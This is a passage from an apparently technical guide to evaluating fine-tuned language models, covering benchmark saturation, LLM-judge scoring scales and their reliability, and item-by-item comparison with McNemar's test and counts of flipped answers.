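Floor effects are the reverse problem. If a base model scores 27% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%, it could lose all the ability the test measures and fall by only 2 points. With 500 items, that is 0.7 standard errors. Such a test may show a gain, but it can't reliably detect a loss. If the score is near zero on a test with open answers, the test itself should be checked for faults. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. After researchers fixed the grading errors and gave the model a less restrictive software setup, it scored 95%.

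### The invented table again

If the two runs count as independent, the one-point fall in general knowledge is about 0.9 standard errors and the 12-point fall in arithmetic about 5.2. The change in general knowledge is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.3, and a 3.3-point fall from 97% would more than double the number of errors. Arithmetic fell by 0.93 in log-odds. The same log-odds fall in general knowledge would have lowered its score to 92.7%, a loss of 4.3 points. The evaluator could have detected that loss, at about three standard errors, but it would have passed under a 5-point tolerance.

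### Sixty benchmarks and their ceilings

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 60 benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. They chose text-only benchmarks that developers use in model reports or researchers often cite, and collected the top five models' scores on each from public leaderboards.

They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model arrives or somebody repairs the test. For example, OpenAI found that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

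To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n_eff is an effective number of items. The index is 1 when the top five are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high", and 14 of the 29 were very high. The leaderboard data for MATH-500, for instance, come from 2025 models such as o3 and Grok 4, so more than 14 are probably very high now.

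The formula covers only the first condition. The paper uses the best observed score in place of the true ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which the paper describes as stagnation. Some of the 29 may therefore have plenty of headroom but fail to separate the current leaders. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly interpret the result as compression among the top models, with no particular raw score at which a benchmark becomes saturated.

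In a regression on many benchmark properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. High saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), but this simple trend was modest and not statistically significant. Larger tests had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula gives a lower index when more items reduce the standard error, even if the scores are the same.

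Neither private test sets nor open-ended answers were reliably associated with saturation, though many people expect both to delay it. The evidence on privacy is limited because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The evidence on format is stronger, with 31 open-ended and 28 closed benchmarks of similar age. Evaluators have little reason to expect more headroom just from making multiple-choice questions open-ended. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of the same age, though age may still explain some of the difference.

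### How much the index depends on one setting

By default, Akhtar and colleagues set n_eff to the square root of the number of items, so a test with 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. They do this because benchmark sizes range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise dominate the results.

This choice can change a benchmark's saturation band. Suppose the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 95% on 1,000 items. With the default, the standard error is 4.9 points, R is 0.41 and the index is about 0.85, which is high saturation. With all 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.88 points, R is 2.3 and the index is about 0.005, which is in the lowest of the paper's five bands. The two models differ significantly by the ordinary formula.

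The paper's sensitivity table is consistent with this example. Changing the effective sample size from the square root of the number of items to the full number left the ranking of benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. Akhtar and colleagues note that most changes were between neighbouring bands, whereas the example above moves three bands. A larger effective sample can only lower the index, so with full sample sizes at most 29 benchmarks would be highly saturated, and possibly far fewer.

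The index can be recalculated with full sample sizes for the five benchmarks that the paper works through:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with full sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
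| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The verdict on MATH-500 still largely holds, because the one-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors even with all 500 items. On LiveCodeBench, the gap becomes 2.9 standard errors, so the verdict no longer holds. The default may reasonably allow for differences in prompts and test conditions between leaderboard entries, but it is too pessimistic for an evaluator who runs two models under identical conditions.

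The index also describes the best models, and the model under evaluation may score far below them. MATH-500 barely helps rank the leaders, but it was one of the most informative tests available for the small Qwen model in the medical fine-tuning experiment, whose score fell from 53.2% to 26.4%. The evaluator should therefore judge headroom from the base model's own score.

### When a high score means mastery

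Akhtar and colleagues call saturation a neutral phenomenon, since scores near the ceiling of a valid benchmark may mean that models have mastered the task it tests. On this view, an evaluator who sees 97% before training and 96% after should conclude that the ability is intact and look for damage elsewhere.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026). They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, examples, temperature or irrelevant noise, and counted a question as robust only if the model gave the same answer every time. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95–97% and robustness was 81–94%. Random errors would have produced robustness of only 33–54%. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained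 92.4% of the variation in robustness, so high scores on these tests do seem to reflect a stable skill.

The same results also show that accuracy can miss differences in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, two versions of gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy, but one was robust on 78% of questions and the other on 56%. Vendrow and colleagues found that on most of their corrected benchmarks, none of the leading models of January 2025 scored 100%. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Such a consistent error is unlikely to be noise, and a score in the high nineties can hide it. A high score may also reflect familiarity with the published questions. *When the Test Stops Telling the Truth* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a newly written equivalent of GSM8K on which some model families scored up to about 8 points lower,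 although the leading models barely dropped.

Two models can also differ in ability even when both answer every question correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives language-model judges only correct solutions to easy items and uses their comparisons to predict how models will do on harder ones. For 16 models, the prediction error was less than a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. The method is not yet dependable, because in mathematics and science it did no better than the baseline in four of ten periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

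The mastery argument has a more basic limit for fine-tuning. If the base model has mastered a test, there is good reason not to expect further gains, but the model may still lose the ability during training. The Qwen model had largely mastered GSM8K before medical training, with a score of 93.0%, but scored 1.1% afterward.

### What to do with a saturated sub-score

The easiest option is to keep the test as a check for losses. Anthropic recommends this for tests of AI agents. Once a system passes nearly all the tasks in a test of new abilities, the tasks "graduate" into a set that developers run continuously to detect losses. The threshold for flagging a loss should depend on the number of errors instead of a fixed drop in points. With 500 items and a base score of 97%, a doubling of errors from 15 to 30 is 2.3 standard errors, which makes it a workable threshold. The evaluator should not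 present a steady score on such a test as evidence that the model has stopped improving.

A test near its ceiling also takes little work to repair. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In the invented example, the base and fine-tuned models made 15 and 20 errors in general knowledge, so this would mean reading at most 35 questions. The method misses faulty questions on which both models agree with the answer key, but it shows whether the remaining errors are the models' mistakes or faults in the test.

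If the evaluator needs to detect gains or small losses, the test has to be harder. The simplest option is to switch to an established successor if one exists, such as MMLU-Pro for MMLU, although the new scores won't be comparable with older results. Otherwise, the evaluator can add harder questions and report their scores separately, so that the easy questions don't dilute any change. Suppose the base model scores 70% on 500 new questions. If the one-point fall in general knowledge reflects a real loss, the same change in log-odds would lower the new score to about 63.4%, a fall of 2.2 standard errors. With questions of the old kind, the evaluator would need about 2,600 in total for the one-point fall to be significant.

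Choosing the harder items from those the base model got wrong biases the comparison in favor of the fine-tuned model. The base score on those items is zero by construction, so the fine-tuned model can only match or beat it, and any question the base model missed through bad luck will tend to look like a gain. It is safer to choose items by how other models did on them, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* does when it separates easy items from hard ones, then run both the base and the fine-tuned model on the new set.

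## Choosing and testing a judge's scoring scale

A model reaches the ceiling of a multiple-choice test by getting nearly every question right, but a judged sub-score can reach its ceiling much earlier because a judge may give top marks to answers with obvious faults. Harder questions don't necessarily fix this, because how much of the difference between two models appears in their marks also depends on the scoring scale, the wording of the criteria and the judge. An evaluator can test all three on the base model's answers before training starts.

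### How a judge produces a mark

The evaluator sends the judge a prompt with the question, the model's answer, sometimes a reference answer, and marking instructions. The instructions can be very short. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked for one number between two limits, based on correctness, completeness and quality, with no explanation. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used judges to mark attempts at research-level mathematics, had the judge write an analysis first and described what the marks from 1 to 10 meant. A 9, for example, was for an essentially correct solution with very minor omissions.

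A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. When the judge model is about to write the mark, it might give "5" a probability of 60%, "4" 35%, and lower marks the rest. The software either takes the most likely mark or draws one at random according to these probabilities, and the evaluator averages the marks over all the answers. This loses a good deal of information, because a clear five and a borderline five count the same, and answers of different quality get the same mark if the judge rarely uses the marks that would separate them.

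In the invented medical example, judged helpfulness averaged 4.6 out of 5 both before and after fine-tuning. Two very different sets of 500 marks have that mean:

| | Fives | Fours | Ones | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0 | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned model | 450 (90%) | 0 | 50 (10%) | 4.6 | 1.20 |

The two means are equal: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. If these were the actual marks, the fine-tuned model would have given 50 very bad answers and the base model none. The share of ones has a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points, so this loss is far too large to be chance.

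Some of the base model's 300 answers that scored five may also be excellent, and others just good enough for a five. If fine-tuning made all the excellent ones just good enough, the mean would still be 4.6. Fine-tuning also cannot raise the score of any of these answers, however much it improves them.

### Ties between better and worse answers

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges give the same mark to answers of different quality. They used 5,000 prompts, each with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve judges marked each answer separately, once on a 1–5 scale and once on a 1–10 scale. The paper reports how often the preferred answer got the higher mark and how often it got at least an equal one. The difference is the share of ties.

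| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for every judge, from an average of 53% to 36%. But many of the broken ties went the wrong way. If a coin toss had settled each remaining tie, the average judge would have put 60.4% of pairs in the right order on the 1–5 scale and 61.0% on the 1–10 scale. Llama gained about 3 points from the extra marks and InternLM gained nothing. Fewer ties are therefore weak evidence that a scale has improved a judge. (GPT-4's preferences are not a perfect standard either, although a better one would probably not rescue InternLM.)

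The marks were also high and unstable. On the 1–10 scale, some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. When judges marked the same answer ten times with some randomness in their output, the most consistent judges gave their most frequent mark only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. If most marks lie between 7 and 9, a random change of one point is half the range in use.

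Girrbach and colleagues propose reading the judge's probabilities instead of the single mark it writes:

weighted mark = Σ k × p(k), where p(k) is the judge's probability for mark k.

If a judge gives one answer a 90% chance of a five and a 10% chance of a four, the answer's weighted mark is 4.9. If the chances for a second answer are 60% and 40%, its weighted mark is 4.6. A judge that always wrote its most likely mark would give both answers a five.

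Compared with ordinary 1–10 marks with ties broken at random, weighting raised the share of pairs in the right order from 74% to 80% for Phi-4 and from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B on ten sets of paired answers. But it lowered the share from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. It failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, because that model did not follow the new prompt.

Two alternatives worked better for Qwen, each putting 78% of pairs in the right order. One uses the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. The other is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations. The probe also reached 73% for Prometheus, up from 66%. However, most of the yes-probabilities were near 0 or 1, and a probe needs training data and access to the judge's internals.

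Weighting marks by the judge's probabilities seems better at breaking ties than at producing accurate marks. On benchmarks with known ratings, weighted marks from Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1 (another specialised judge) correlated with those ratings about as well as ordinary marks did. An evaluator who cannot see a judge's probabilities can approximate the weighted mark by averaging several sampled marks for each answer.

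### Converting marks to a 0–100 scale

Evaluators often convert judge marks to a 0–100 scale so that they can put them next to accuracy scores. For marks from 1 to 5, two common formulas give different results:

| Mark, x | 100 × (x − 1)/4 | 100 × x/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 |
| 4.2 | 80 | 84 |
| 4.6 | 90 | 92 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

A rise from 4.2 to 4.6 is a gain of 10 points by the first formula and 8 by the second. Every change is 1.25 times as large under the first formula, which can affect a verdict. If helpfulness fell by 0.22 marks, the loss would be 5.5 points by the first formula and 4.4 by the second, so a 5-point tolerance would flag it only under the first.

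The first formula is the better default for a 1–5 scale, because it gives the worst answer a 0. Dividing by 5 is correct for a scale that starts at 0. Papers sometimes call both scales "five-point", so a reader can't always tell which formula the evaluator should have used. Reporting the original marks along with the formula is safest.

### Which scale agrees best with people

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with people. Six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, with tasks ranging from comparing the meaning of two sentences to assessing a chatbot's answers. Everyone could give fractional scores, so the experiment varied the range of numbers but not how finely a rater could divide it.

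The paper measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which equals 1 if two sets of marks match exactly. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if a judge ranks every item correctly but marks them all too high.

| Scale | Judges' average against people's average | Reliability of the judges' average | Reliability of the people's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.957 |
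| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.947 | 0.953 |

Judges agreed with people most on the 0–5 scale, but its lead over 0–100 is small, and with 150 items, coefficients of this size have a standard error of roughly 0.02. The evidence that 0–10 is worse is stronger, though inconsistency among the human raters may explain some of the difference. Reliability among the six male raters was 0.836 on 0–10, compared with 0.904 on 0–5. The judges agreed with one another very slightly more on 0–10, even though they agreed least with people on that scale, so agreement among judges is not enough to choose a scale.

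The best scale also varied by benchmark. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, agreement was highest on 0–10, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100. For STS-B, the sentence-comparison task, 0–100 did best, at 0.928 compared with 0.905 on 0–5. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so the MT-Bench coefficients have standard errors of around 0.15, and the differences between them could well be noise.

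The level of agreement matters more for most evaluations of fine-tuned models. On MT-Bench and on SummEval, a set of text summaries, agreement between judges and people stayed below 0.6 on all three scales. Judging helpfulness is much more like these tasks than like comparing sentences, so an evaluator who picks 0–5 because of its overall agreement of 0.853 should expect much lower agreement on helpfulness.

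### The same answers on thirteen scales

Kim and colleagues kept the answers, criteria and judge the same and changed only the numbers on the scoring scale. In their main experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and marked them on 13 scales, some ordinary and some deliberately awkward. The researchers then converted every mark so that the bottom of its scale became 0 and the top became 100.

On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, the same answers scored 97.4 on a 0–5 scale, 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100, and 89.9 on an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48. If an evaluator had scored the base model on 0–5 and the fine-tuned model on 0–100, the change of scale alone would have looked like a 4.1-point loss from fine-tuning.

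This is partly because judges favour certain numbers. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the top mark in 78.9% of 2,284 judgments. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 most often, in 58.5% of judgments. Converted to a 0–100 scale, a 7.0 becomes 100 × (7.0 − 6.2)/(7.2 − 6.2) = 80, although the judge may have been using it as a top mark.

With the 6.2–7.2 scale, 64.8% of marks on MATH-500 differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points. Explicitly telling the judge to give a perfect answer the maximum score cut this share to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the same instruction only cut it from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because it is harder to say when an open-ended answer is perfect.

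The scale did not change the order of the models. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini mark answers from eight models on six scales, and the ranking was the same every time. But the gaps between neighbouring models changed considerably, as these Arena-Hard results show:

| Scale | GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4o-mini's lead over Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 0–10 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
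| 0–100 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.74–1.48 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| −2.35–7.85 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

A stable order may be enough for a leaderboard, but evaluating a fine-tuned model also requires knowing the size of the change, and here the same pair of models could be 1.3 or 4.4 points apart. The eight models also differed widely, scoring from 42 to 96 on the 0–5 scale, so their stable ranking is weak evidence that a base model and a fine-tuned version one point apart would keep their order.

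Li and colleagues have human marks for every item, so their results can support a choice among three ordinary scales, at least for similar tasks and judges. Kim and colleagues have no human marks for Arena-Hard, so their experiment can't establish whether 97.4 or 89.9 is closer to the truth. It is much better at showing that the scale alone can change a score, although some of the changes in individual marks may be ordinary variation between runs. Neither study tests a 1–5 scale or compares a base model with its fine-tuned version.

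The 0–5 scale agreed best with people overall, but it left GPT-5-mini only 2.6 points of headroom on Arena-Hard. The 0–100 scale left 6.7 points but narrowed the best model's lead. For a before-and-after comparison, a 0–5 scale is a reasonable place to start, as long as a pilot shows that the scores spread out. If they do not, changing the judge or the criteria will probably help more than using a finer scale.

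### Ceilings that come from the judge

Son and colleagues provide a clear case of a ceiling caused by the judge. They collected ten solutions to each of 70 research-level mathematics problems, five that experts had confirmed were right and five they had confirmed were wrong. Four judges marked the solutions from 1 to 10 with the same instructions. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used much of the scale, but the marks from Qwen3-30B and especially Qwen3-235B clustered near 10. Half the solutions were wrong, so their quality cannot explain the high marks.

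The crowded marks still helped distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers compared every right solution with every wrong solution to the same problem, counting a success when the right one got the higher mark and half a success for a tie. Qwen3-235B scored 69.5% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.4%. The marks probably remained informative because each judge marked every solution 64 times, and even a judge that usually gives 10 will do so less often for a doubtful solution. Qwen's top-marked solution was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. That gap might well have been larger with a single mark per solution.

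Changing the instructions and the scale made little difference to how the GPT-OSS judges ranked the solutions. Rankings made with a 0–7 scale or a correct-or-incorrect verdict had correlations between 0.91 and 0.96 with one another and with the original rankings. The researchers ran this check only on the judges whose marks were already spread out, so the result does not show whether another scale would have helped Qwen.

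### Rewriting vague criteria as countable ones

If nearly every answer gets a top mark, the criteria may be too vague for a judge to apply strictly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* by rewriting their criteria so that a judge could count specific features, then having several judges mark the same answers again. Their main study, of 49 models in emotional-support conversations, found a serious decline in one ability that the average score hid.

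For the hypothetical medical model, an evaluator might replace "gives safe and complete advice" with four yes-or-no questions. Does the answer include the maximum dose? Does it mention interactions with other medicines? Does it explain when to seek urgent help? Does it avoid contradicting the patient's notes? The score is the number of yes answers.

The rewrite reduced disagreement among strong judges by 85%, and they agreed exactly in 19 of 20 cases. It barely changed the marks of a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Huang and colleagues conclude that better criteria can fix disagreement caused by vague wording, but that only a more capable judge can fix the rest. With only 20 cases, the experiment shows that rewriting can help but doesn't give a good estimate of how much it usually helps.

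*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) provides evidence for the same conclusion. Two judges marked 26 answers to research questions on four criteria. Their agreement was 0.812 on the only criterion with a countable definition, which was whether an answer combined at least two papers. The correlation between their rankings was indistinguishable from zero on groundedness, which was whether the sources supported the answer. The criteria differed in subject as well as wording, so countability may not fully explain the difference in agreement.

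The evaluator has to check whether the new checklist spreads out the models' scores, as well as whether judges agree. If every answer satisfies the checklist, judges could agree perfectly and the models would still be tied.

The paper uses "structural" for two situations that rewriting cannot fix. In one, the models do not differ on the criterion, so their scores should be close. In the other, the judge is too weak to detect a real difference. An evaluator who confuses the two could report a judge's weakness as evidence that fine-tuning did no harm. A stronger judge may detect a difference that a weaker one missed, and scoring answers with deliberately inserted faults tests whether a judge detects differences at all. If a strong judge marks down the faulty answers but still gives both models similar scores, the models are much more likely to be similar on that criterion.

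A countable checklist can also miss serious flaws. A medical answer could satisfy all four questions above and still confuse the patient. Evaluators should check some of the rewritten marks against people's overall assessments, especially if the judges now agree almost perfectly.

### When another judge reverses the result

Judges can also cluster their scores near the bottom of a scale, which leaves little room to show a loss. Huang and colleagues found an extreme case in a criterion called trait contradiction severity. Their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 222 conversations at 8 or higher out of 10, while GPT-5.4 scored 218 of those below 3. Across all the conversations in the comparison, the two judges' scores had a correlation of −0.375, so an improvement according to one would often have been a decline according to the other.

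The instructions probably caused the problem, because they did not make clear whether 10 meant many contradictions or none. The researchers removed the criterion from their main results. Repeating the marking with Claude would not have revealed the fault, because a judge can misread a scale the same way every time. In their wider data, disagreement between judges was about 15 times as large as the variation when one judge marked the same conversation twice.

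Measured changes can depend on the judge even when the direction of the scale is clear. On another criterion, whether a model listens before giving advice, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.40 marks lower than Opus 4.5 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and 0.56 lower when GPT-5.4 was. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. When GLM-5 was the judge, Opus 4.6 scored 0.05 higher (95% interval −0.10 to +0.19), so an evaluator using only GLM-5 would have reported no loss.

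GLM-5's scores also changed less than Claude's in all six version-to-version comparisons on this criterion. Huang and colleagues suspect that Claude favours newer models from its own family, which could explain the larger gains in its scores but not the fall, which also appears in GPT-5.4's scores. GLM-5 may distinguish less between these models, but the figures alone are not enough to establish that.

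A judge's marks can agree closely across repeated runs because they are crowded near the top of the scale. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 10 would agree with itself perfectly. When Claude marked the same conversations twice, it gave identical marks more than 90% of the time on two criteria, partly because nearly all the marks were close to the maximum.

If a judge tends to favour one system, adding questions does not remove that tendency, but averaging over several judges dilutes it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how the reliability of a judged benchmark depends on the number of questions and judges. On three of the paper's four benchmarks, two judges with 30 questions gave more reliable results than one judge could with any number of questions. On the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 questions to match them. These figures depend on which judges the analysis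 includes, but adding a second judge from another model family is clearly worth considering before adding hundreds of questions.

### Testing the scale before and after training

The evaluator can start with a pilot on about 100 of the base model's answers. The instructions should say which end of the scale is better, what an answer must do to get the top mark, and what distinguishes neighbouring marks. Two people can mark the same answers without seeing the judge's marks. Trying both 0–5 and 0–100 on this set takes little effort and shows which scale works for this task and judge.

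Next, the evaluator should plot how often the judge gave each mark and calculate the share at the top. GPT-5-mini's 78.9%, for example, is more than five times the 15% threshold that medical researchers used for the shoulder questionnaire. A judge with a high share can still be useful, especially for detecting serious losses, but the evaluator should report the share for both models next to the mean. In the example with two means of 4.6, the top share would have shown the rise from 60% to 90%, and the bottom share would have shown the 50 scores of 1.

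To test whether the judge can detect a loss of quality, the evaluator can take 50 answers that scored five and insert one realistic fault into each, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. Suppose each fault should lower the score by one mark, but the judge lowers it in only 20 cases, or 40%. If fine-tuning adds such a fault to 10% of the model's answers, the mean falls by 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. With 500 answers from each model and a standard deviation of 0.49, the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.031, so the evaluator would probably miss the loss. If the judge caught every fault, the mean would fall by 0.10, which is more than three standard errors. The faults should vary in difficulty, because a judge that catches a dose ten times too high may miss a subtle omission.

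If many marks are still tied after training, the evaluator can show the judge both models' answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Girrbach and colleagues note that this can reduce ties. Li and colleagues point out that judges often favour longer answers or the one that comes later. To control for order, the evaluator should show the judge each pair in both orders and count a preference only if it stays the same. Suppose the judge consistently prefers the base model for 180 prompts and the fine-tuned model for 120, and has no consistent preference for the other 200. The difference of 60 is about 3.5 times its standard error of √300, or 17.3, even if the average marks are identical. This comparison does not show whether either answer is good enough to use, so it should supplement the marks.

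The evaluator should score both models with the same judge version, instructions, scale and settings. If any of these changes between the two evaluations, the evaluator should score the base model's answers again rather than reuse the old scores. This may be the only option if a company withdraws the judge. When Huang and colleagues tried to use five older Claude versions in May 2026, none was still available through Anthropic's service. If the evaluator has saved the full answers and not only their scores, a new judge can score both sets.

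## Comparing the two models item by item

Subtracting one model's sub-score from the other's shows how many more or fewer items the fine-tuned model got right, but not which ones. An evaluator who has saved the individual answers can compare them item by item without running the models again. This comparison shows which items the fine-tuned model newly gets right or wrong, gives a more sensitive test of whether a change is real, and identifies the answers a person should read.

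### Four outcomes for each item

Both models may get an item right, or both may get it wrong. Otherwise the item is a flip, which counts as lost if only the base model got it right and as gained if only the fine-tuned model did. In the invented medical example, suppose the 500 items in each of two tests came out like this:

| | Both right | Lost | Gained | Both wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
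| Arithmetic | 375 | 75 | 15 | 35 | −12 points |
| General knowledge | 470 | 15 | 10 | 5 | −1 point |

The one-point fall in general knowledge comes from 25 flips. The fine-tuned model corrected 10 of the base model's 15 errors and made 15 new ones, so the two models now fail on largely different questions. Models with equal scores can differ on far more items. If two models each score 80% on 500 items, they might fail the same 100, or each might solve all 100 that the other fails.

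In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They studied compressed models, which developers make cheaper to run by methods such as storing the weights with less precision. Accuracy often barely changed after compression, because similar numbers of answers flipped in each direction. The researchers argued that developers should report the share of flips alongside accuracy, because users may notice the changed answers.

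### McNemar's test

Items on which the models agree carry no information about which model is better, so a test published by the statistician McNemar in 1947 uses only the flips. If training had left accuracy unchanged, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With b items lost and c gained, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two models have the same underlying accuracy, McNemar's statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For arithmetic, the statistic is (75 − 15)² / 90 = 40, and a value at least that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion comparisons. For general knowledge, it is (15 − 10)² / 25 = 1, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 32% of the time.

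The formula is an approximation and is less accurate when there are few flips. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it, which would give 38.7 and 0.64 here. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the approximation by calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly. Its test looks only for losses, which suits compression, but fine-tuning can also improve a model, so testing in both directions is usually better.

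The evaluator will also want to know how large the change is. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the standard error of the change for n shared items:

SE = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

For arithmetic, the paired standard error is √(90 − 7.2) / 500, or 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 points if we treat the two scores as independent. The 95% interval for the loss is 8.4 to 15.6 points. Pairing reduces the standard error most when the models rarely disagree. In that paper's own comparisons, each on 100 questions before and after fine-tuning, the paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

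Testing many sub-scores also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With nine independent benchmarks and a 5% threshold, that chance is 37% even if training changed nothing. Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test to account for this. It finds the benchmark with the largest drop relative to its standard error, then simulates the whole evaluation many times, with a coin toss deciding the direction of each flip. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the largest drop is at least as big as the real one.

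They also describe a pooled test, which adds up the flips from all benchmarks. In their simulations, it was the most sensitive method when scores fell slightly on every benchmark, while the max drop test was best when scores fell on only one. The pooled test can be misleading for fine-tuning. In the invented example, the medical gains outweigh the arithmetic losses, so the test would detect nothing.

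### Flips without a loss

Many items can flip even when a model has not become worse. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with exactly the same command on 25,282 items from six benchmarks, and the score flipped on 1.3% of the items. Changing the hardware or the software that runs the model flipped up to 2.8%, although in theory neither should affect its answers. Small rounding errors can change a word, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

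Two compressed versions of the same model show why the direction of the flips matters:

| Version | Items that flipped | Change in accuracy | p-value (pooled test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| KV-FP8 | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |

The flip rates are almost equal, but only the second version got worse. Judging by its percentages, it lost roughly 1,240 items and gained 1,040, a clear imbalance at that sample size. The first version's flips split almost evenly between losses and gains. Dutta and colleagues were right that accuracy alone can hide changed behaviour, but a rule that rejects any model with more than 5% flips would reject both versions.

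### Forgetting across training stages

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of comparison to almost 30 combinations of model and training. They define forgetting as the share of all items a model loses, and backward transfer as the share it gains. They argue for counting the two separately because facts are not interchangeable, since knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. This argument is persuasive for factual questions but weaker for arithmetic, where each item is mostly one more example of the same skill.

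The models answered multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 subjects. The table gives some of the results, corrected for guessing.

| Training | Resulting model | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pre-training, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 8.0% | 8.9% |
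| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a pre-trained model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9% | 6.2% |
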